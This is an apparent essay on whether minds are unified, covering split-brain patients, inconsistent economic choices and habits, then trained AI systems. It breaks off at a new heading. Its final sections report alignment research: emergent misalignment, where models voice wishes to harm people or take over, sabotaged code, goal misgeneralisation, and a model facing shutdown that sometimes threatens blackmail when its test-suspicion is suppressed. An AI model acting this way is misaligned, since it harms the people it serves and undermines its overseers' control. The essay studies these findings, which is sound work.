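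The researchers had expected BT to combine what he saw but not what he touched, because the splenium mainly connects visual areas. Yet he showed no deficit on any test. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found a similar contrast in brain scans in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. Activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with a partial cut, even with one centimetre of the callosum left, while a complete cut severely disrupted this coordination. An abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, which seems to be an early report of the same project, covers two patients with partial cuts and three with complete ones.

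BT's brain may have rerouted its connections in the six years between his surgery and the tests. Earlier patients with only the splenium left, tested within six months of surgery, had some deficits. But nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so he may never have had deficits.

Bekir and colleagues take the three complete cases as evidence against Pinto's claim that control stays unified. The touch results support them, especially TJ's, but the naming results are less clear. In this study, three correct answers out of five count as guessing but four don't, so a single object separates NR from BT. The visual test also required a spoken answer, so it didn't check whether these patients could point with either hand to something they saw on one side, as Pinto's patients could. The three patients had surgery between six months and three years before testing, whereas DDC and DDV had theirs decades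 before, as Discover notes. If TJ can locate touch across hands when retested in ten years, that would suggest that patients develop over time the abilities Pinto found.

### Counting minds

If the test of a unified consciousness is whether it can compare its contents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, split-brain patients are unified only for some purposes. De Haan and colleagues report that when two figures appear on opposite sides of the visual field, patients usually can't say whether two shapes match, but they can say whether two lines would meet if extended.

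Thomas Nagel considered the main ways of counting a split-brain patient's minds in a 1971 essay. If the only mind is in the left hemisphere, the right one must be an automaton, but it understands words and chooses matching objects, which we would take as signs of a mind in anyone else. If there are two minds, it is strange that the patient behaves so normally outside the laboratory. If there is one mind, it perceives both shapes at once but can't compare them, which is hard to imagine. And if a second mind exists only during experiments, nothing about flashing pictures on a screen explains how it comes into being. Nagel concluded that these patients have no definite number of minds, because the ordinary idea of a single mind assumes a degree of integration that they have only in part.

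The philosopher Tim Bayne argues that split-brain patients have a single stream of consciousness that switches between hemispheres. An experiment with faces made of two different halves fits this proposal. When patients named the face, they mostly went by the half on the right, and when they matched it to a picture, they mostly went by the half on the left, whichever hand they used. On Bayne's view, the task determines which hemisphere is conscious at that moment. The parallel searches and the double memory test are harder for him to explain, because he has to say that one hemisphere did its share unconsciously.

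Others hold that consciousness can be partly unified. The patient might experience each shape together with the positions of both shapes, without experiencing the two shapes together. This view describes the test results well, but it is hard to imagine what such an experience would be like.

Elizabeth Schechter argues in her 2018 book *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that a split-brain patient has two minds, and that each hemisphere supports a thinker with its own experiences and intentions. She holds that the two thinkers are still one person because neither distinguishes itself from the other. Each uses "I", in speech or thought, for the whole human being, and treats everything that body does as its own action. The shovel case fits her account well, because the patient explained his left hand's choice as his own. People with an alien hand sometimes say that someone else moved it.

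A critic could say that two people who shared a body without realising it would also mistake themselves for one person. Schechter can answer that being a person partly consists in thinking of oneself as a person, so there is no further fact for the two thinkers to be mistaken about. This resembles Korsgaard's view that agents make themselves, though Schechter's thinkers don't have to choose according to principles.

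### Unity from outside the callosum

A patient could have two streams of consciousness and still be one agent, if both streams served the same goals. Joseph Bogen, who operated on many of these patients, was struck by their "social ordinariness", and patients report feeling unchanged. Conflicts between the hands mostly fade after the first weeks. De Haan and colleagues caution that nobody has observed patients' everyday behaviour in much detail, but on present evidence, one set of goals describes it about as well as it describes anyone else's.

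The patient's body, surroundings and past could produce much of this unity without the callosum. She can walk to only one place at a time. When she moves her eyes, both hemispheres receive images that had reached only one, which is why experimenters flash their pictures so briefly. She has one stomach, so both hemispheres respond to the same hunger. They also share decades of habits and plans from before the operation. Two controllers that had never exchanged a signal might therefore choose the same action, such as reaching for the kettle at breakfast.

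In *Hemispheric disparity theory*, Wafa (2026) proposes something similar and calls the contribution of the surroundings "reality feedback". The theory is speculative, but researchers can test that part. Another abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes scanning eight patients, six with complete cuts, at rest and during a film to find out whether shared input alone can make disconnected hemispheres look connected.

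The main alternative is that the remaining pathways carry more than rough locations. Sperry described a woman who giggled when a picture of a nude appeared on her left. She said she had seen only a flash of light and blamed the funny machine for her laughter. The emotion had apparently reached her left hemisphere, but the picture had not. If feelings cross in this way, the two hemispheres might share a sense of what is good or bad but few details, which would help keep their goals aligned.

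De Haan and colleagues propose an experiment that could help separate these explanations. The patient would choose one of four options by imagining a particular activity, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents should often choose differently, but their shared past would make them agree more often than if they guessed at random. If each hemisphere picked the same favourite option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, they would match on 52% of trials without communicating (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). Researchers would therefore have to compare the observed agreement with the rate expected from each hemisphere's own habits, not with the 25% expected from random guessing.

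If the two hemispheres' choices matched on nearly every trial, even when the options were arbitrary and the patient's eyes and face were kept still, their shared body, surroundings and past would not be enough to explain the patient's unity. Some pathway inside the brain would have to be coordinating the choices.

A harder test would give the hemispheres different pasts. In the early 1960s, Colwyn Trevarthen used polarised light to teach opposite rules to the two hemispheres of monkeys at the same time, and some animals learned both. A human version might teach one hemisphere that red cards win money and the other that green ones do, then let the patient choose freely for several weeks. If a shared past keeps the hemispheres acting together, she should waver between the colours or reach for both. If she settled on one colour with no sign of conflict, and neither hemisphere had seen the other's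 cards, the explanation would have to lie in her remaining neural connections.

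## Whether people's choices fit one set of preferences

A person with an intact brain can also make choices that no single set of goals would produce. Economists can detect this without examining her brain, using the idea of *revealed preference*. A shopper who buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If B was cheaper than A, this shows that she strictly prefers A, because she could have bought B and spent the remaining money on something else as well.

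Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2 on Monday, and a shopper spends £10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for £8. On Tuesday apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she spends £10 on 4 apples and 2 pears, although Monday's basket would now cost only £8. Monday's choice implies that she prefers the basket with more pears, but Tuesday's implies the opposite. If she prefers more fruit to less and her tastes did not change overnight, no single ranking of the baskets fits both choices.

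The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* rules out contradictions like this one, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom, some utility function fits all of them. The axiom doesn't restrict what people prefer, so someone who spends all her money on pears every day satisfies it.

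Purchases either satisfy the axiom or violate it, so Afriat also devised an index of how close they come to satisfying it. To calculate it, an economist counts a rejected basket as evidence only if it cost no more than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear, so perfectly consistent purchases score 1. At a fraction of 0.9, the limit is £9. Both rejected baskets cost £8, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8, the limit is £8, exactly what each rejected basket cost. Her purchases then show only that she likes each basket at least as much as the other, so she may like them equally. Her index is therefore 0.8.

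### A large test in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test online with 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one and that each was equally likely. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, as the prices of apples and pears did. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid her €0.25 for each point in the account selected for that round.

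The average index in the Dutch sample was 0.881, so removing a typical person's contradictions required shrinking her budgets by about 12%. In an earlier laboratory version, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices each and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, those with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points below younger ones.

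Consistency in the experiment also correlated with wealth. Among 517 households, wealth was about 18% higher when the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. Other versions of the analysis gave 15% to 19%. The correlation may reflect carefulness more than unified goals, since people who take care over a dull online task may also take care over their savings.

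People can score high and still choose badly. Each account was equally likely to pay, so putting 2 points in the cheaper account and 4 in the more expensive one gives the same gamble as the reverse but costs more. To catch this, the researchers added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

Participants also made all 25 choices on one screen in one sitting. A participant who always put the same number of points in both accounts would score 1, but that rule might have nothing to do with how she chooses a pension or a lunch. To find out whether one set of preferences applies in different situations, researchers have to compare a person's choices across them.

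### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic made such a comparison by asking about the same bets in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

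In one pair of bets, the safe bet and the long shot pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone with a single scale of value should ask more for the bet she chose. But 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

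Two further experiments tested whether this depended on the procedure. In one, students named the most they would pay to play each bet. In the other, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider.

| Experiment | Chose the long shot | Priced the long shot higher | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
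| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary sale | 49% | 88% | 43% | 3% |
| Imaginary purchase | 47% | 61% | 27% | 13% |
| Real money | 43% | 70% | 32% | 5% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The students' prices support this explanation. In the imaginary sale, they priced long shots at $3.56 more than the bets would pay on average, but safe bets at 7 cents less. When students named buying prices, the relative size of the two prizes predicted which bet they priced higher, but not which one they chose. The amounts they could lose influenced their choices but not their prices.

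In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported that the reversals persisted under stricter controls and stronger incentives, which they had suspected would reduce or eliminate them. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. In some later experiments, repetition and feedback made reversals about equally common in both directions, as one would expect from random error.

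### How much random error explains

People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize that varied in size. One man always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. For prizes in between, his acceptance rate rose steadily from 7% to 93%. A softmax rule applied to a single scale of value would produce much the same pattern.

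Random error alone does not explain Lichtenstein and Slovic's results. Suppose each student really preferred one bet in each pair and was equally likely to slip whichever bet that was. Slips can move a majority towards 50%, but not past it. In the imaginary sale, students priced the long shot higher in 88% of pairs, so at least 88% of their real preferences must have favoured it. Even with some slips when choosing, they would have chosen it more than half the time, but they chose it in 49% of pairs. For error to explain this, their choices would have to be as random as a coin toss. That is hard to believe, because students who later reversed rated their original preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong").

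Slips might be more common for one bet than for the other. A student who is unsure what the long shot is worth could plausibly ask any price up to $16, but nobody would ask more than $4 for the safe bet. Uncertainty would then push up prices for the long shot.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested the role of randomness in preference reversals by valuing bets in two ways. They asked people to state what each bet was worth, and also had the same people choose repeatedly between each bet and various sums of money. From these choices they inferred the sum that each person found as attractive as the bet. The usual reversals were strong when they used the stated values, but largely disappeared when they used the inferred values, and those that remained were small.

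One ranking plus noise describes people's choices between bets fairly well, but not their choices and stated prices together. Loomes and Pogrebna found that each kind of answer was regular on its own, and concluded that the two tasks seem to draw on very different mental processes. Collins and James (2015) similarly attribute reversals, where people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, to a combination of random choice and the way people have to respond.

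### Stale popcorn

Few people price gambles in daily life, so they might just lack practice. *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) studied something many of its participants had done often, eating popcorn at the cinema. The researchers gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn each to eat during fifteen minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people got the same popcorn in a meeting room, where they watched music videos. Some boxes held popcorn that was an hour old, and the rest held stale popcorn that was a week old. Afterwards everyone rated the popcorn and reported how often they ate popcorn at the cinema. People with strong popcorn habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did.

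A second experiment, with 89 people, took place entirely at the cinema. The box had a handle that occupied one hand, so people had to eat with the other, and the researchers varied whether that was the hand they usually ate with. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how much of the box people ate when the food was stale and when it was fresh.

| Condition | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
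| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cinema | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| Meeting room | −11 | −17 | −23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | −12 | −1 | +9 |
| Cinema, other hand | 0 | −6 | −13 |

Neal and colleagues conclude that people with strong habits ate the same amount of stale and fresh popcorn in the cinema, but that taste affected how much they ate when they were moved to a new place or made to switch hands. The effect of switching hands is evidence against the explanation that regular popcorn eaters simply enjoy having popcorn with a film, whatever it tastes like, because switching hands shouldn't change how much they value that experience. They were, however, more likely to describe eating popcorn in terms such as "part of the movie experience".

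The statistical evidence is weaker than the conclusion. Among people with strong habits, the 10-point difference in the cinema was not significant, but its margin of error includes a drop of 23 points, the same as in the meeting room. The tests of whether habit, freshness and setting acted together only narrowly passed the usual threshold, with p = 0.043 and p = 0.029. The researchers could not assign people to have strong habits, so habitual eaters may have differed from the others in some other way.

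Later attempts to create such habits in the laboratory have mostly failed. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for snacks, then fed them one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days kept pressing. Three later studies did not find this effect of longer training. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* reports that even prolonged training on people's own phones did not make them measurably less sensitive to the value of what they earned.

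Two of the three studies had found that most participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack however long they had trained, which could mean that habits form in a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a simpler explanation is that people who are full may still want to earn a snack for later. The researchers therefore used money instead, and changed one of the two outcomes from a gain into a loss. Most of their 107 students responded to the change, regardless of how long they had trained. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

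None of these studies repeats the popcorn experiment, in which people had formed their habits over years of going to the cinema. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues don't deny that people have habits. They cite experiments in which people gave a well-practised response when rushed but followed their goals when they had more time. This suggests that a person can have a trained policy that usually stays hidden because she can override it.

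Some habit researchers now think that habits and goals normally cooperate. Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, writes that habits guide behaviour alongside goals and help people reach long-term ones. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who, while thinking about his research, walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he notices, he heads for an open one, so his destination stayed the same even though he took the first route out of habit.

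### Behaviour that varies by situation

The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda thought that the way a person's behavior varies between situations could itself be stable. In a 1994 study with Jack Wright, they used observers' records of how children at a summer camp behaved over six weeks in several kinds of situation, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. They compared each child with the other children in the same situation, because nearly everybody is more aggressive when teased.

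One child might be unusually aggressive when adults warned him but not when other children teased him, and another might show the reverse. To see whether such patterns were stable, the researchers split the occasions into two halves and compared each child's pattern between them. The patterns agreed moderately well for verbal aggression and for compliance, and less well for behaviour such as physical aggression. Mischel and Shoda called such patterns *if-then* patterns, as in "if an adult warns him, then he shouts".

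These patterns repeat, which is evidence that the variation is not all noise. But an agent with one set of goals would also behave differently in different situations. For example, a boy who above all wants not to be bossed about has good reason to shout at adults and be friendly with children. Mischel and Shoda attributed the patterns to one lasting personality, in which different situations activate different thoughts and feelings. William Fleeson reported in 2001 that people's behaviour varied widely within a few days, but their average behaviour was very similar from one week to the next.

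### Three explanations

These findings support three explanations of inconsistency. A person may have one set of preferences and make random errors. She may have no settled preference about many things and construct one when asked, based on whatever the question draws her attention to. Or she may have several policies, each stable in the context where she learned it.

| What the experimenter does | One set of preferences plus noise | Preferences constructed on the spot | Separate policies |
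| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats a question in the same setting | Answers vary around one ranking | Similar answers, if the same features attract attention | Similar answers |
| Asks in a different way | No systematic change | Systematic change, even on unfamiliar questions | Change only if the new form triggers a different learned response |
| Moves a familiar activity to a new place | No systematic change | Change, if the place draws attention to something else | Change mainly in people with a history of doing it in the old place |

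Loomes and Pogrebna's repeated choices fit the noise explanation. The difference between choices and prices better fits the idea that people construct preferences when asked, because the students reversed their preferences on bets they had never seen before. The experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods also fit that idea better. The popcorn results are the best evidence of separate policies, since the effect of place depended on people's past behaviour there, but they are statistically fragile.

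Construction and separate policies can be hard to distinguish, because "start from the biggest prize and adjust downwards" is itself a policy, which people may have learned by haggling. The two explanations differ on whether a person's history in a particular context matters. A researcher could test this by paying randomly chosen people who rarely eat popcorn to eat it at every film for a year, while others ate it equally often at home. If only the cinema group then ignored staleness in the cinema, and both groups noticed it in a meeting room, the effect would have to come from what the cinema group had learned in the cinema.

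### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists often respond to inconsistent choices by trying to work out what a person would choose if she made no mistakes, so that they can recommend policies that help her get it. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that economists who do this picture a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell that distorts her choices.

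They object that psychology provides no evidence of such an inner agent. Processes such as attention and habit produce both the supposed mistakes and the supposedly correct choices, so there is no reason to expect that removing the mistakes would leave coherent preferences. For example, a diner might choose cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, she might still prefer whichever is at the front. Her reasoning would contain no error, and nothing in it would determine which of the two she really prefers.

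The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If someone with a peanut allergy orders a dish without knowing that it contains peanuts, economists can sensibly ask what she would have ordered had she known. They are trying to judge what would be good for her, which doesn't require her to have a complete set of hidden preferences.

This reply works well for mistakes about facts, but less well for preference reversals. The student who chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot had all the relevant information both times. An economist can tell her that a dealer could use her answers to take money from her. That is a reason to change one of her answers, but not a reason to change the price rather than the choice. Infante and colleagues seem right that in such cases the economist would be supplying the missing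 preference, not discovering it.

### Finding out what someone wants

If people have one set of preferences plus noise, you can find out what someone wants by asking several times and taking their most frequent answer. That would work for Mosteller and Nogee's gambler, whose answers changed from day to day but who accepted the bet steadily more often as the prize grew.

If she constructs her preferences on the spot, she may have no answer until somebody asks, and the way they ask helps produce it. An adviser can still give her time and accurate information, and ask the question in several ways. If she gives the same answer each time, there is good reason to act on it. If her answers differ, as the students' did, the adviser should say so rather than report one as her true preference. Sugden's own proposal avoids the problem by judging economic arrangements by how much opportunity they give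 people to get whatever they want, whether or not their wants are consistent.

If a person has separate policies for different places, an answer she gives in one place may be a poor guide to what she does in another. Regular cinema-goers surveyed in a meeting room would truthfully say that they dislike stale popcorn, but their answers would not predict what they eat at the cinema. To find out which policy a person wants to govern her behaviour, someone would have to show her both patterns and ask which she endorses. Even then, her answer might depend on where she was asked.

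## What each view predicts for trained AI systems

Researchers can run a trained AI system thousands of times from the same starting point, edit its internal activity, or train it on one narrow task and see what else changes. These experiments, which they can't do on a person, should help show whether training produces something closer to a single agent or to a patchwork.

Most of these systems are *neural networks*, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, scores the results by a rule called the *training objective*, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. A network that scores well might contain a goal of its own, or a large collection of rules that each worked on some of the training examples. A *language model*, which learns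 by predicting the next piece of text, might instead have learned to simulate characters who have goals. Any of these networks might also share information among its parts through something like a global workspace.

| If training produces | In unfamiliar situations, the system should | Inside it, researchers should find | Narrow further training should |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One learned goal | Find new ways to reach the same outcome, even if it is the wrong one | A representation of the goal and a search through possible actions | Change behaviour everywhere if it alters the goal, and otherwise change little |
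| Many policies | Do what worked in the training situations that this one resembles | Many mechanisms, each with its own triggers | Affect only similar situations |
| A simulated character | Do what that kind of character would do | Representations of traits that it also uses for other characters | Spread to whatever else goes with that kind of character |
| A shared workspace | Combine information in new ways, with practised skills running separately | A small set of representations that many parts of the network use | Spread to tasks that draw on the workspace |

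These possibilities can overlap. A simulated character could have a single goal, for example, and a workspace could serve any of the other three.

### Networks that search for themselves

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains the clearest counterpart to the unified-agent view. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good weights. If it produces a network that also searches, the network is a *learned optimiser*, and its objective may differ from the training objective. As a loose analogy, they point to evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but produced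 people who sometimes choose not to have children.

Whether training produces such a network depends partly on how varied its tasks are. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a network has no need to search. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model for harder cases, in which

optimisation per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the total effort that training can spend, N is the number of situations that each need a different policy, x is the amount of search the network does itself, and f(x) is the effort training spends building that ability. Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of search takes 50 units of effort to build. With 10 situations, a network that never searches gets 100 units of tuning for each, while one with 10 units of search gets 50 units of tuning plus 10 of search, or 60. With 1,000 situations, the first gets 1 unit for each and the second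 gets 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

The model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, and this assumption favours search. Training also changes a network gradually, so training may never find a search procedure that is useless until nearly complete. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks were probably collections of finely tuned rules. They assumed that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

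### Early experiments in mazes and games

Hubinger and colleagues imagined a system that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it might head for the door or for the objects, since its training fits both goals.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments that produced this kind of failure, now called *goal misgeneralisation*. They trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. In another experiment, a simulated mouse that had always found cheese at the top right of a maze went there even after the cheese had moved. The agents were still competent, as a learned optimiser with the wrong goal would be, but "keep going right" is also a policy that an agent can follow without search.

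A team led by the AI researcher Alex Turner then looked inside a network trained on a version of the maze task. They found activity that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly steer the mouse by editing it. The network's behaviour seemed to depend on both the cheese and the corner. Turner, on his website TurnTrout, calls this work strong evidence that such systems learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. He is judging his own team's work on one small network, and most current systems train on far more varied tasks.

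### Shard theory

Turner had proposed the idea of blended goals with Quintin Pope in 2022, to explain both people and machines. In their *shard theory*, a *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The sight is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Repeated rewards of this kind build a friendship shard.

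The overview *Shard Theory* describes a simpler case, in which a child learns to reach for a red lollipop. Reward strengthens whatever computation responded to a red disc in the centre of the child's view. If crying brings a lollipop close enough to trigger that computation, reward strengthens the crying too. Turner thinks the theory explains why people care more about people they can see, since they usually learned to care about people in front of them.

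Interviewing Pope, Filan (2023) contrasted a superhuman AI that ruthlessly maximises one thing with a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". But shard theory allows shards to vary widely in complexity. The lollipop shard is close to a reflex, whereas a LessWrong forum summary, also called *Shard Theory*, suggests that shards in large networks could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. Such shards would be subagents, so the theory's proponents need to specify which kind to expect before anyone can test it.

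Language models seem to use narrow rules for some tasks. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out internally that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Its makers attribute the wrong answer to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. In 2025, researchers traced how another Claude model added two-digit numbers and found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Similarly, Gazzaniga's split-brain patient gave a plausible explanation for pointing at the shovel without access to the actual cause.

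### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a possibility that applies only to systems trained on human writing. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and credit the basic idea to earlier writers. In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict text, which requires it to represent the people in the text. Suppose a story says that Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate *personas*.

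In *post-training*, developers train the model on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reinforce helpful answers. On the persona selection model, post-training refines one of the characters the network learned to simulate in pre-training, and that character's traits largely determine how the system behaves. The network would then be able to produce many agents, but a user would normally interact with only one.

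This could explain a result called *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a language model to write code with security flaws in response to simple programming requests. Afterwards, it sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained no such statements. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned in this way.

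According to Marks and colleagues, training a model to give a certain answer strengthens the kinds of character who would give it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being helpful and 1% to it being malicious. A helpful programmer might slip a security flaw into one program in 1,000, and a malicious one into every second program. After a single flawed program, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 83%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, and the probability would stay at 1%. This fits experiments in which models trained on the same flawed code do not become broadly misaligned if the prompts ask for it. But Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that further training only updates probabilities in this way.

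In emergent misalignment, a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is evidence against a simple patchwork, in which training on code should affect mainly code. A single learned goal could explain the result if the training had changed that goal from helping people to harming them. But a goal can't easily explain a related experiment, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states. Both behaviors fit a character living in the nineteenth century. However, the insecure-code model answered most questions normally, so its training had not simply replaced one character with another.

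Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that became stronger in misaligned versions of the model. The same pattern responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. This fits the idea that the extra training drew on a type of character the model had already learned.

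The persona selection model is hard to refute, however. Marks and colleagues explain strange behaviour, such as the answer to 3 + 5 = 8, as the network trying and failing to portray the Assistant, as an actor might fail to make sense of contradictory stage directions. That may be true, but under this explanation, behaviour unlike any person's need not count against the theory. They also warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret the representations that a model reuses from pre-training, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is.

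### Whether anything lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a system's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant. At one extreme, the *shoggoth* view holds that the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them, so it could stop doing so in unusual circumstances. At the other extreme, the *operating system* view holds that the network only runs a simulation and has no more goals than the laws of physics do. If so, anyone who fully understood the Assistant could predict the system's goals.

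In one experiment that bears on the disagreement, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would solve an easy probability problem. If it landed tails, the Assistant would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was not speaking as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the Assistant's preferred task, whereas the same model after only pre-training usually gave each outcome about 50%.

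Post-training can affect text outside the Assistant's own answers, and the finished model does more than predict text. Defenders of the shoggoth view could say that the network itself now has preferences, while defenders of the operating system view could say that the Assistant's traits have spread to the rest of the simulation. Other evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. That output showed no sign of the network pursuing goals of its own.

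An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which character the model simulates. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, neither character lies, but the system as a whole still misleads the user.

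Marks and colleagues think the answer might change as post-training grows. Networks trained from scratch on chess learn to play better than any human without simulating people, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas. But if a network can already simulate agents, adapting that ability may be easier than developing a new one.

### A workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that some Claude models have something like a global workspace. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point, averaged over a thousand texts. Together, these patterns define what they call the *J-space*. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models*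 (2026), reports that the J-space can hold a few dozen concepts and accounts for under 10% of the model's internal activity.

The researchers tested what the J-space does by editing it. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the J-space before it answered, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match, so several processes were using the same representation.

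Other skills don't depend on the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. When researchers deleted the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero. This resembles the division between contention scheduling and supervised action.

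The J-space also contains traces of goals. In a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared there even when it answered ordinary programming requests. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that the executive planning to shut it down was having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. When researchers removed the patterns linked to suspecting a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This could mean it has different policies for tests and real situations, but an agent with one set of goals could also behave differently once it stopped believing the situation was staged.

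*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains outside experts' assessments of the research. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, call the research a landmark. They note that the original draft did not show ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing response that the theory predicts, though later analyses found that ambiguous evidence quickly settled into one interpretation.

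Patrick Butlin and three other researchers accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, in which each item competes with the others for entry and influences what comes next. The method looks for anything that makes words more likely, so it would group the representations even if they became available through several unrelated mechanisms. A set like that would provide less integration than a workspace does, which matters for the patchwork view. Even a unified stream, like the brain's workspace, could serve parts with different goals.

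### An agent in a grid

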